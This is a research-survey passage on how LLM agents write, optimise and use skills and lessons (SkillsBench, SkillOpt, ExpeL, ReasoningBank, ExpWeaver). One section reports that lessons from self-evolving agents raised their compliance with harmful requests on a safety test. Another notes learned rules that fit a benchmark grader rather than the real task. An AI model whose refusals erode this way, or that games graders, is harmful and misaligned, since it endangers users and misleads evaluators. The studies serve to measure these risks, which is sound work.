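By 2026 a typical skill had become a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference files, rather than a single program. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skills help on 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. People wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

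In three of these combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before attempting each task. The table shows the change in pass rate in percentage points.

| Agent software and model | Pass rate without skills | Skills from people | Skills from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

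Based on the logs, there seem to be three causes. The agent sometimes never opened the skills it had written, sometimes wrote skills instead of working on the task, and sometimes wrote skills that were wrong but worded with confidence.

SkillsBench tests something different from Voyager's approach. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents in SkillsBench write their skills after seeing the task and use them at once. They have no experience to draw on, and a model that doesn't know how to do a job cannot write good instructions for it. The size of the loss also depends on the version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points for an earlier version with different tasks and models.

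Models do better with skills that a system has revised automatically. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench with skills it optimised from a generic starting text, compared with 56.4% with skills written by people, 45.5% with no skills, and 42.9% with skills the agent wrote for itself.

Adding more skills can reduce their benefit. In Li and colleagues' tests, tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Skills that consisted of exhaustive documentation added only 0.7 points. A large library also makes it harder to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that human-written skills helped less when agents had to choose which ones to load, and less still when the researchers added irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites similar findings that agents with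 large libraries failed partly because they picked the wrong skill, not only because the skills took up space.

### Testing a skill before keeping it

Voyager saves a program after one success. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, set a stricter condition. Their system maintains a single document of written instructions for each type of task. One model attempts a batch of training tasks, and a second model reads the results and proposes a few changes to the document, by default no more than four at a time. The system then tests the revised document $s'$ against the current one, $s$, on a separate set of tasks $D_{\text{sel}}$, and keeps the revision only if

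$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{sel}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{sel}}} r(x, s') \;>\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{sel}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{sel}}} r(x, s)$$

where $r(x, s)$ is the agent's score on task $x$ with document $s$. A tie counts as a rejection. The editing model sees a list of recently rejected changes so that it doesn't propose them again. A third set of tasks, which plays no part in the editing, supplies the final score.

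Most proposals fail this test. In six runs with GPT-5.5, each on a different benchmark, the system accepted one to four revisions per run, and the final documents were 379 to 1,995 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-5.5's average score rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%. Instructions written by people raised it to about 74%, so roughly 15 of the 23.5 points could be gained without learning from experience. More than half of the remaining gain came from one set of mathematics questions.

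Yang and colleagues credit the acceptance test with keeping out harmful changes. Their ablations remove the limit on changes, the list of rejected changes and a slower update that compares successive versions, but they never remove the acceptance test, so its own contribution is unclear.

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) tested SkillOpt and two similar systems on other benchmarks, including command-line work and business workflows, and found almost no benefit. Across 16 learned skills, the average success rate was 0.1 points higher than with the starting document. Of the 97 revisions the systems tested, 91 lengthened the document, and about half of the added rules required the agent to recheck its work. The agents followed these rules, taking more steps at higher cost without solving more tasks. SkillOpt's largest gains had come on spreadsheets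 and office documents, where strict answer formats leave more errors that a short rule can fix.

The two studies' results on transfer also differ. Yang and colleagues moved a spreadsheet skill from Codex to Claude Code, both running GPT-5.5, and the score rose from 22.1% to 81.8%. A spreadsheet skill learned with GPT-5.4 helped the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano by only 3 points, compared with 19 points for a skill learned with GPT-5.4-nano itself. In the later study, skills did not carry over to another model or benchmark.

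### Reading a library of code

A reader can check exactly what code will do, which is an advantage over Reflexion's notes. One of the programs in Voyager's library, `craftWoodenPlanks`, checks whether the character has a log and, if not, calls another skill to mine one. It doesn't then check which type of log was mined, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined type and fails. The character presumably already had a log when the agent saved the program, so the fault didn't show up in the critic's check. A programmer could find the fault in a minute, fix it with one line, and run the program to confirm the repair.

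Checking one program is much easier than surveying hundreds. A reader would probably start with the names, which can be misleading. `mineCobblestone` sounds general but always mines eight blocks, even though Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write generic, reusable functions. The name `smeltFiveRawIronV2` suggests an earlier version, but the code contains no record of what was wrong with that version or whether other programs still call it. An agent that hard-codes five into one program may later write a nearly identical one for ten.

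Nested calls make the programs harder to understand. To know what `mineCobblestone` will do, a reader must also open `craftWoodenPickaxe` and any skills it calls, and a fault in one of them affects every program that depends on it. The descriptions are easier to skim, but a model writes them from the code, not from a test of what the code does. A short script that does one complete job, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet's solver for the Game of 24 number puzzle, avoids most of these problems.

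Voyager's library also leaves out most of the agent's judgment. It contains programs that worked, but Voyager discards the failed versions and the critic's advice after the task. The curriculum chooses what to attempt next and keeps only lists of completed and failed tasks. A reader can learn how the agent makes a pickaxe, but not which other methods it tried or why it preferred this one.

SkillOpt's documents are easier to survey because a person can read one in minutes, and they can show what the agent has really learned. One spreadsheet rule is to write calculated values into cells instead of leaving formulas for Excel to evaluate. This raises the score because the benchmark's grader reads only the values, but someone who wanted a working spreadsheet might prefer the formulas. On the mathematics test, the score rose from 37.6% to 66.9% with a single accepted revision. The rule that Yang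 and colleagues print from that document is to choose the strongest justified theorem among the multiple-choice answers, which is at least partly a lesson about how to take this test.

The system also logs which changes it applied, so a reader can trace each sentence to the revision that introduced it. But readers can't tell from the log which sentence helped, because the acceptance test gives one score to several changes at once. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve the reason for each lesson by linking it to the run it came from and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. Agents that could follow these links averaged 90.2% across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0% for agents that had only the lessons. The links would also let a person check the evidence behind a lesson, although the summary is a model's interpretation.

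## ExpeL: a list of rules edited by vote

Voyager discards its failed programs, but the agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps its failed attempts, because comparing one with a successful attempt at the same task can show what made the difference. The agent practises on training tasks, a model distils the results into a numbered list of rules, and the agent then gets one attempt at each new task. The researchers compare this to a student who works through practice problems before an exam. They ran the experiments in July and August 2023, and the paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024.

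### From practice to a list

During practice, the agent retries each failed task up to three times, writing a Reflexion-style note before each retry. Every attempt, successful or not, goes into a pool of trajectories. The agent runs on GPT-3.5 in both practice and the final test.

After practice, GPT-4 reads the pool in small batches. Some batches pair a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task. Others contain four or eight successes at different tasks, so that GPT-4 can look for habits they share. The prompt also includes the current list, which starts out empty, and GPT-4 can make up to four changes per batch. It can add a rule, edit one that is not general enough, upvote one that is strongly relevant, or downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another. Under the prompt's instructions, rules must be general and must not mention particular attempts.

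Each rule has a counter $c$. If a rule has received $u$ upvotes, $e$ edits and $d$ downvotes since GPT-4 added it, then

$$c = 2 + u + e - d$$

and ExpeL deletes the rule when $c$ reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because even a successful attempt can contain bad habits, which GPT-4 might turn into a bad rule. In the invented example below, GPT-4 edits two rules for a household robot over four batches.

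| Batch | GPT-4's changes | Counter of A | Counter of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds A, "Look for pans on the stove" | 2 | |
| 2 | Upvotes A; adds B, "Open every drawer before checking the worktops" | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Edits A to "Look for items where people normally use them"; downvotes B | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Downvotes B | 4 | 0 (deleted) |

Rule A ends with a counter of 4, although its only upvote was for an earlier wording about pans. A rule that GPT-4 adds and never edits or votes on again stays on the list with a counter of 2.

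Voting therefore shortens the list only if GPT-4 downvotes rules. According to an undated review of the released code, also titled *ExpeL*, a downvote subtracts 3 instead of 1 when the list is too long, which is enough to delete a new rule at once. The code also ignores any attempt to add a rule whose text is already on the list.

### Rules or remembered attempts?

At test time, the agent receives the whole list. It also receives successful trajectories from the pool, chosen because their tasks resemble the new one. It gets up to six for HotpotQA and two each for ALFWorld and WebShop. These trajectories replace the hand-written examples in the prompt of the baseline agent, ReAct. Any improvement could come from the rules, the trajectories, or both, so Zhao and colleagues also tested each without the other.

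| Environment | ReAct | Rules only | Trajectories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, success rate | 28% | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ALFWorld, success rate | 40% | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| WebShop, score from 0 to 1 | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.701 |

On HotpotQA, most of the gain came from the rules. Removing them from the full agent lost 8 of the 11 points gained, while removing the trajectories lost 3. The trajectories mattered more on ALFWorld, where removing them lost 9 of the 19 points gained and removing the rules lost 4. Either source alone could supply the remaining 6 points.

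On WebShop, where the score measures how closely a purchase matches the request, neither rules nor trajectories alone raised the score much. Using both raised it by 0.036, more than the sum of their separate gains, so the improvement can't be credited to just one of them. Success rates were nearly equal, at 37% with rules only and 38% with trajectories only. The paper gives no margin of error for the WebShop scores, and a gain this small may not be reliable.

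Zhao and colleagues attribute the contrast to the skills each environment requires. HotpotQA depends on analysing search results, where general advice can help, while ALFWorld depends on specific sequences of actions, which a past trajectory shows directly. The results for ALFWorld's six task types partly fit this explanation. On heating tasks, ReAct succeeded 13% of the time, the agent with only rules 12%, and the agent with only trajectories 43%. On cleaning tasks, however, the rules alone reached 87%, and adding trajectories lowered this to 74%. The 134 tasks average about 22 per type, so a few tasks can change these percentages substantially.

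Later work supports the value of raw experience on ALFWorld. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found that reusing an agent's own successful trajectories raised its success rate more than upgrading the model from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o. The choice of trajectory also matters. ExpeL's success rate fell from 59% to 42.5% when it picked trajectories at random instead of by similarity, below the 50% it achieved with rules and hand-written examples.

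On ALFWorld, the full agent solved 59.0% of tasks, compared with 54.5% for the agent that had trajectories but no rules. When both could retry failed tasks three times with Reflexion, the full agent still led, 64.2% to 60.4%.

These comparisons give each agent the same number of test attempts, but not the same amount of computing. On HotpotQA, ExpeL used an average of 4,310 tokens per attempt, compared with 1,320 for ReAct and 3,609 for the agent with only trajectories. These figures exclude the practice attempts and GPT-4's work on the list. But with one attempt, ExpeL roughly matched Reflexion after three retries on HotpotQA (39% against 40%) and beat it on ALFWorld (59% against 54%).

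### How much came from GPT-4?

GPT-4 wrote the rules for an agent that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Some of the gain might therefore be GPT-4's general knowledge instead of anything the agent learned in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested other ways of producing the list on HotpotQA:

| Source of the rules | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rules (ReAct) | 28% |
| GPT-4, also shown the agent's reflections | 29% |
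| GPT-3.5 | 32% |
| People who had studied the agent's mistakes | 32% |
| GPT-4 (standard ExpeL) | 39% |

When GPT-3.5 wrote the rules, the gain fell from 11 points to 4. If that version still used retrieved trajectories, as the comparison with standard ExpeL implies, GPT-3.5's rules added only one point to the 31% achieved with trajectories alone. An agent writing its own lessons with this design would have gained very little from them in 2023.

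However, when GPT-4 wrote rules from only the hand-written examples in the prompt, without any practice attempts, the agent did no better than ReAct. The agent improved more when the pool included retries, which supply the pairs of failed and successful attempts.

Showing GPT-4 the agent's reflections made the rules worse. The researchers suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations, which misled GPT-4. A wrong note in Reflexion affects retries of one task, but a rule based on that note would affect every later task.

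The benefit also shrank with a stronger agent. In *AutoManual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reran ExpeL on ALFWorld with newer models. ExpeL raised the success rate from 41.9% to 52.2% with GPT-3.5-turbo as the agent, but only from 76.8% to 79.2% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo wrote the rules in both cases, so the stronger agent may have had less to learn from them. In this rerun, Reflexion, which retries failed tasks, beat ExpeL with both models.

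### Moving the rules to another task

FEVER is a set of claims that an agent must mark as supported, refuted or impossible to settle, using the same Wikipedia search tool as HotpotQA. To test whether the HotpotQA rules carry over to FEVER, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few worked FEVER examples and had it rewrite the rules as one paragraph of advice. The agent then received the paragraph and the same examples, but no trajectories from HotpotQA, so any gain over ReAct had to come from the advice.

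ReAct scored 63%, and the agent with the paragraph scored 70%. When GPT-4 rewrote the rules without being given the FEVER examples, the agent scored 65%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Most of the improvement therefore depended on GPT-4 adapting the advice to the new task. The experiment had no control in which GPT-4 wrote advice from the FEVER examples without the HotpotQA rules, so we can't tell how much of the 7-point gain came from experience on HotpotQA.

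### Can a reader predict what the agent will do?

The paper's appendix prints an example list of rules for each environment (13 for HotpotQA, 20 for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop), and a person can read all 48 in a few minutes.

Most of the rules are too general to predict a particular decision by the agent. Someone who had never seen HotpotQA could have written the advice to break complex questions into smaller parts, rephrase failed searches, and check the answer before finishing. The generality is deliberate, and *InsightEmb* (2026) still prompts for "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL" rules and forbids mention of specific trials.

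Some rules also conflict. On WebShop, one rule is to avoid overly specific searches, while another is to include every requirement of the task in the search. A reader who knew both rules could not predict what the agent would search for. On HotpotQA, the first rule is to exhaust all possible searches before concluding, though the agent has only seven steps. Another is to consider, after several failed searches, that the answer may already be in the results.

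That last rule may have led the agent to guess, though its wording covers only a careful review of earlier results. One question asked which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939. ReAct ran out of steps and answered that no information was available. ExpeL went back to a player it had found earlier and, without confirming his nickname, assumed he was the right man and answered "Oklahoma Sooners", which was correct. Guessing is a good policy on a test that gives no credit for admitting ignorance. But two other rules on the list call for verifying the answer before concluding, so a reader who trusted them would have expected the agent not to guess.

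A few rules are specific enough to be useful. One ALFWorld rule is to search where people normally use an item. Its example is that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. In a task that called for a pan, ReAct planned to search the countertops, cabinets and drawers, and failed. ExpeL started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one. A reader could have predicted this from the rule, although the agent also had retrieved trajectories, which may have shown it the same thing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues later scrambled ExpeL's insights to test whether agents follow such rules.

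The general wording of ExpeL's rules leaves out steps needed for ALFWorld's desk-lamp tasks. The closest rule is to interact physically with an item instead of only thinking about examining it, which doesn't specify picking the item up or switching on the lamp. The agent solved none of these tasks with only the rules, 17% with only trajectories, and 39% with both.

Chen and colleagues call ExpeL's rules "armchair general". In their system, AutoManual, the agent uses the rules during practice, and a model updates them after each task. Each rule comes with an example from a trajectory. The manual includes the lamp procedure step by step and a rule that the agent can hold only one object at a time. The example for that rule is an episode in which trying to pick up a second statue produced "Nothing happens". With GPT-3.5-turbo as the agent, the full system solved every lamp task, compared with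 37% for a version that had saved code and reflections but no rules. Removing the examples, which would also help a person understand the rules, lowered overall success on ALFWorld from 86.2% to 76.8%.

### What the counter leaves out

An upvote records that GPT-4 judged a rule relevant while reading one batch of trajectories. It doesn't record that an agent followed the rule and succeeded, because GPT-4 writes and votes on the whole list after practice has ended. A counter of 6 could come from agreement across several different tasks or from repeated approval of a platitude. The counter doesn't show which batches the votes came from, separate upvotes from edits, or show how many downvotes the rule has received. The list keeps no trace of deleted rules, so a reader can't learn which ideas GPT-4 considered and rejected.

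GPT-4 was supposed to downvote duplicate rules, but some remained. Two of the 13 HotpotQA rules give nearly the same advice about keeping a separate record of each entity in a comparison, and several WebShop rules repeat the instruction to select the right product option. Chen and colleagues tried using scores to decide which rules to delete, but the scores were unreliable because the model was overconfident about every rule. Their system, AutoManual, instead limits the list to 12 rules. When the list grows longer, a model rereads the trajectories behind overlapping rules and merges or deletes some of the rules. Even so, the finished manual contains two nearly identical rules about desk lamps.

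Keeping the evidence for each rule requires a separate record. The system in *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) logs the observed outcomes that bear on each rule and never erases an entry, even after it retires the rule. AutoManual logs the episodes in which the agent applied a rule or a model revised it. Removing these logs lowered AutoManual's success rate on ALFWorld by less than one point, which is unsurprising because the acting agent never sees them, but Chen and colleagues found them very useful for debugging.

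## Whether agents act on the lessons they are given

An ExpeL rule can receive upvotes without changing what the agent does. A direct way to test whether lessons matter is to damage them and see whether the agent does worse. Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the ExpeL researchers, ran this test on four systems, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks, and also damaged raw experience for comparison. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

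### The four systems

ExpeL gives its agent both rules and past trajectories. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps one document of advice that a model rewrites after every task. The version in this experiment also shows the agent the three most similar past questions with their answers.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent only lessons. A model judges each attempt without an answer key, then writes several lessons from it, which are strategies if the attempt succeeded and warnings if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system simply adds new lessons to its store, and for each new task it adds the lessons from the most similar past tasks to the agent's instructions. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%.

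G-Memory is a shared memory for a team of agents working on a task together. It stores trimmed records of the team's past work and general insights drawn from them, and gives each agent the parts that seem relevant to its job. In the experiment, its trajectories came from a reference set that people had curated in advance and from the team's own records.

### How to damage a lesson

The table shows each kind of damage.

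| Damage | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The heading stays, the steps go | The heading stays, the lessons go |
| Shuffle | The steps appear in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories from unrelated tasks | General remarks on another subject |
| Corrupt | Not used | Error markers replace some of the words |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of meaningless symbols |

In one example, the agent has to find out why a Russian grand duke's wife died. The retrieved trajectory shows how an earlier attempt worked out which of two men died first. After shuffling, the message that the answer is correct comes before the searches that led to the answer. The advice in the retrieved lessons is to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. The irrelevant version replaces this advice with remarks such as the claim that art expresses human creativity, and the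 filler version replaces it with a numbered list of dots, asterisks and hash marks.

Filler tests something that removing the lessons does not. Removal takes away the advice, but it also takes away a block of text and the heading that announces lessons from experience. Filler takes away only the advice. If $p$ is the agent's success rate, the full effect of the lessons splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{lessons}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{lessons}} - p_{\text{filler}}) + (p_{\text{filler}} - p_{\text{none}})$$

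The first bracket is the effect of the lessons' content, and the second is the effect of having a block of text there at all. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent succeeds on 50% of tasks with lessons, 49% with filler and 42% with neither. Removing the lessons lowers its success rate by 8 percentage points, but only 1 of those points is due to their content.

### Trajectories matter more than lessons

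Agents usually did worse when their trajectories were damaged, but mostly not when their lessons were. With G-Memory and Qwen3-235B, the agents completed 78.4% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. When irrelevant trajectories replaced the reference set, they completed 47.8%, or 41 fewer tasks. They completed nine fewer tasks (6.8 points) when the team's own trajectories were emptied, and one fewer when symbols replaced the lessons.

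GPT-5.2 behaved similarly. Shuffling the steps in the team's own trajectories cut its ALFWorld success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. Damaging the lessons had small, inconsistent effects, and in several cases the agents did slightly better.

ExpeL showed the same contrast with GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HotpotQA, Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones. Larger Qwen3 models succeeded more often but were no more sensitive to their lessons, across six models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The contrast was weaker on questions that test knowledge. Dynamic Cheatsheet's agent was about equally sensitive to both kinds of damage on graduate-level science questions and engineering exam questions.

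The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the trajectories were damaged more severely than the lessons. In ExpeL, trajectories take the place of hand-written examples, so emptying them may leave the agent with no demonstration of how to format an action. In the paper's example of an irrelevant trajectory, the agent is asked where a singer's father was born, searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitated this would do badly even if it had learned nothing from the original trajectory. The example of a corrupted lesson still contains most of its words, and a reader can easily recover the advice.

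### When symbols work as well as lessons

In ExpeL, removing the lessons altogether also made little difference, so scrambling them could not take away much benefit. The agent may already get the same information from the trajectories. ReasoningBank allows a cleaner test because its agent sees no trajectories.

Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four WebArena websites. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, hardly lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. Zhao and colleagues found that the content of the lessons also made little difference for Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

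This is a serious problem for the claim that the lessons hold what the agent has learned. Writing a list of symbols requires no experience, so if the list helps as much as the lessons do, the agent improved because its prompt changed, not because it learned from earlier tasks. A test that only deletes the store can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Nobody has explained why symbols should help. The researchers suggest that the agent responds to the presence or style of the text block. Perhaps a heading that labels the text as past experience makes the model plan more carefully, but the experiment doesn't test this.

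One of Ouyang and colleagues' results fits the idea that the content of lessons matters little. The model that judges ReasoningBank's attempts was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping website, so the system sometimes drew strategies from failures and warnings from successes. When they simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, the agent's success rate hardly changed. An agent that paid little attention to its lessons would produce the same result, although Ouyang and colleagues take it as a sign of robustness.

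Other results in the ReasoningBank paper, however, suggest that the content of the experience added to the prompt matters, not just its presence. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) also adds a block of past experience, in the form of routines from successful attempts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 41.7% to 46.3%, while AWM lowered it to 40.8%. Learning from failures as well as successes also raised ReasoningBank's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%, a difference of only six tasks out of 187.

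### Three possible causes

The first explanation Zhao and colleagues give is that lessons are often too vague to guide a decision or don't fit the task. Lessons may also be wrong, in which case an agent loses nothing by ignoring them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often write faulty lessons even from useful experience.

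To see how lessons go wrong, the researchers collected WebArena tasks that ReasoningBank's agent completed without lessons but failed with them. They sorted the failures into three types: the agent drifted from the user's goal towards one the lesson implied, trusted the lesson's description of a page whose actual layout was different, or jumped to a conclusion without checking.

| Model and website | Drifted from the goal | Trusted a wrong description | Concluded too early |
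|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shopping | 45.2% | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, site administration | 40.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, forum | 26.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maps | 18.8% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shopping | 79.2% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, site administration | 75.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, forum | 61.9% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, maps | 74.1% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

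Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since the agent's output varies from run to run. But where a lesson did cause the failure, the agent must have acted on it, so it misused the lesson rather than ignored it.

In one case, the agent had to look for chargers made by Anker. It recalled a lesson on what to do when search results are incomplete, and told the user that the results contained no Anker chargers. When it ran without lessons, it submitted the search properly and listed several Anker chargers.

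Another case shows that the evaluator's verdicts can be unreliable. A user asked what refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. One lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed this advice and reported $2,126.32, the total of an order from October 2022. The evaluator rejected the answer as incomplete. Without lessons, the agent opened a different cancelled order, reported $365.42 and passed. But another example in the same paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the accepted answer seems to be for the wrong year. The case is still good evidence that the lesson influenced the agent, though the evaluator's verdicts don't reliably show that it did harm.

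The second proposed cause lies inside the model. The researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influences the output, using a method based on integrated gradients. In the simplified version they used to save computing, the score of a prompt segment $G$ is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, $|G|$ is the number of tokens in the segment, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the output. A high score means that small changes to the segment would affect the prediction a lot. With ExpeL on ALFWorld, the lessons scored low in Qwen3 models of every size, whether or not they were damaged. Past trajectories scored higher, and the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers of the model.

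But the researchers took this measurement just before the agent's last action. If a rule had sent the agent to the stove at the start, the record of the current attempt would already reflect its effect. A low score therefore doesn't show that the lesson had no influence earlier.

Finally, the model may already be able to do the task without the lessons. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B with ExpeL on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

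| Condition | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing damaged | 62% | 48% |
| Trajectories damaged | 63–65% | 43–47% |
| Lessons damaged | 63–65% | 44–47% |

Neither kind of damage had much effect. Such tasks cannot show whether an agent would use its lessons if it needed them, so the results are not evidence that the agent ignores its lessons. ALFWorld and WebArena are more informative because past experience makes a clear difference there.

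### What an average can hide

Faithfulness is about whether agents act on their lessons, but the researchers' main evidence is success rates. An agent can follow a lesson and take a shorter route on a task it would have completed anyway. Ouyang and colleagues found, for example, that ReasoningBank cut the average number of steps from 6.8 to 4.7 on shopping tasks that the agent completed. Whether symbols would have saved as many steps is unknown.

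The samples are also small. With 100 questions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for a single run and about 7 for the difference between two independent runs. Sonnet 4.6's range of 47% to 56% on HotpotQA is therefore consistent with lessons having no effect or raising the success rate by several points. ExpeL's rules raised the HotpotQA success rate by 8 points in the original study, and this test could miss an effect of that size.

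Gains and losses can also cancel out. If lessons turn ten failures in a hundred tasks into successes and ten successes into failures, the success rate stays the same even though the lessons changed one outcome in five. This could explain ExpeL's insensitivity, but not the ReasoningBank result, where removing the lessons lowered the success rate and replacing them with symbols restored it.

Reversing a lesson would be a better test than scrambling it. For example, ExpeL's rule to search where people normally use an item could be changed to say that the agent should search cabinets and drawers first. If an agent looking for a pan then opened the cabinets before checking the stove, the rule would clearly be driving its behaviour, whether or not it found the pan. The Magnolia researchers saw something close to this by accident when their chemistry agent reproduced an outdated setting until they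 corrected the entry.

### Lessons that made agents less safe

The same research group later found that lessons can strongly affect whether an agent refuses a harmful request. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents use ReasoningBank to collect lessons from harmless tasks. They then gave the agents harmful requests from BrowserART, a safety test for web-browsing agents. As a control, they replaced the lessons with the same length of additional general instructions. The table shows how often the agents carried out the requests.

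| Model | Before learning | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length therefore doesn't explain the change. The researchers attribute it to the lessons' content, because advice on completing tasks encourages the agent to act instead of refusing. However, the control also lacked the heading that presents the text as past experience. A list of symbols under that heading might also have encouraged the agents to act, but the study didn't test this.

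A further experiment gives better evidence that the content of lessons matters. The researchers added lessons from 50 harmful tasks to GPT-4o's store. When the lessons described how the agent had carried out the tasks, it complied with more and more harmful requests as it kept learning. When they described refusals, compliance rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Both stores used the same format, so the difference must come from the lessons' content.

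In Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank's lessons scored consistently high for influence on the output, while ExpeL's scored low. This may be partly because ReasoningBank doesn't give the agent past trajectories alongside the lessons.

### Letting the agent ask for a lesson

Most systems supply lessons at the start of a task, long before the agent reaches the decision they concern. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExpWeaver, which lets the agent request lessons during its reasoning by writing a marker that triggers retrieval. ExpWeaver changes only when the agent receives the stored lessons, not their content.

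They compared it with two controls. In one, the agent asked for lessons and received nothing. In the other, the agent received lessons at random steps, about as often as it would have asked for them. The table shows the results with ReasoningBank, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks and model | Lessons on request | Nothing on request | Lessons at random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
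| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-32B | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 45.3 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 |

Across all the comparisons, including six similar ones with G-Memory, withholding the requested text lowered the score every time, by an average of 3.4 points. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, giving agents real lessons at random steps was worse than giving them none. The agents were evidently not ignoring the text, since it could distract them. But the study had no version that supplied symbols on request, so it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the advice itself.

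When an agent asks for lessons, the request is recorded in a form that a person can read. On ALFWorld, agents asked mostly at the first step, and sometimes again after several failed searches for an object. With ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B consulted its lessons about twice per ALFWorld task. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 consultations on each of the three sets of tasks, so any improvement there cannot have come from reading the lessons.

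### A second agent that decides when to remind

*Remember When It Matters*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meta, has a separate memory agent decide the timing. The researchers noticed that agents often read a requirement early in a long task and later violated it, even when it was still in the context window.

The memory agent watches the acting agent and edits a store of facts about the task, attempts and their outcomes. It also keeps progress notes that the acting agent never sees. In the experiments, after every step, it looked at the last eight messages, updated the store, and then either wrote a short reminder for the acting agent's next decision or stayed silent.

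With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, a gain of seven tasks out of 85. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, its score rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the gains were about 2.5 points on each benchmark.

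The reminders changed what the agent did. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. The agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim when it had no reminders, but relied on the records when it had them. This reminder was specific and arrived just before the decision it concerned, unlike a general rule, such as "verify information," at the top of a long prompt.

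The stored notes account for less of the improvement than the headline figures suggest. In a version without a store, Opus 4.6 read the recent messages and gave advice directly. The difference between the results with and without the store, on τ²-Bench's 278 conversations, shows how much the notes added.

| Version | Successful conversations |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 153 |
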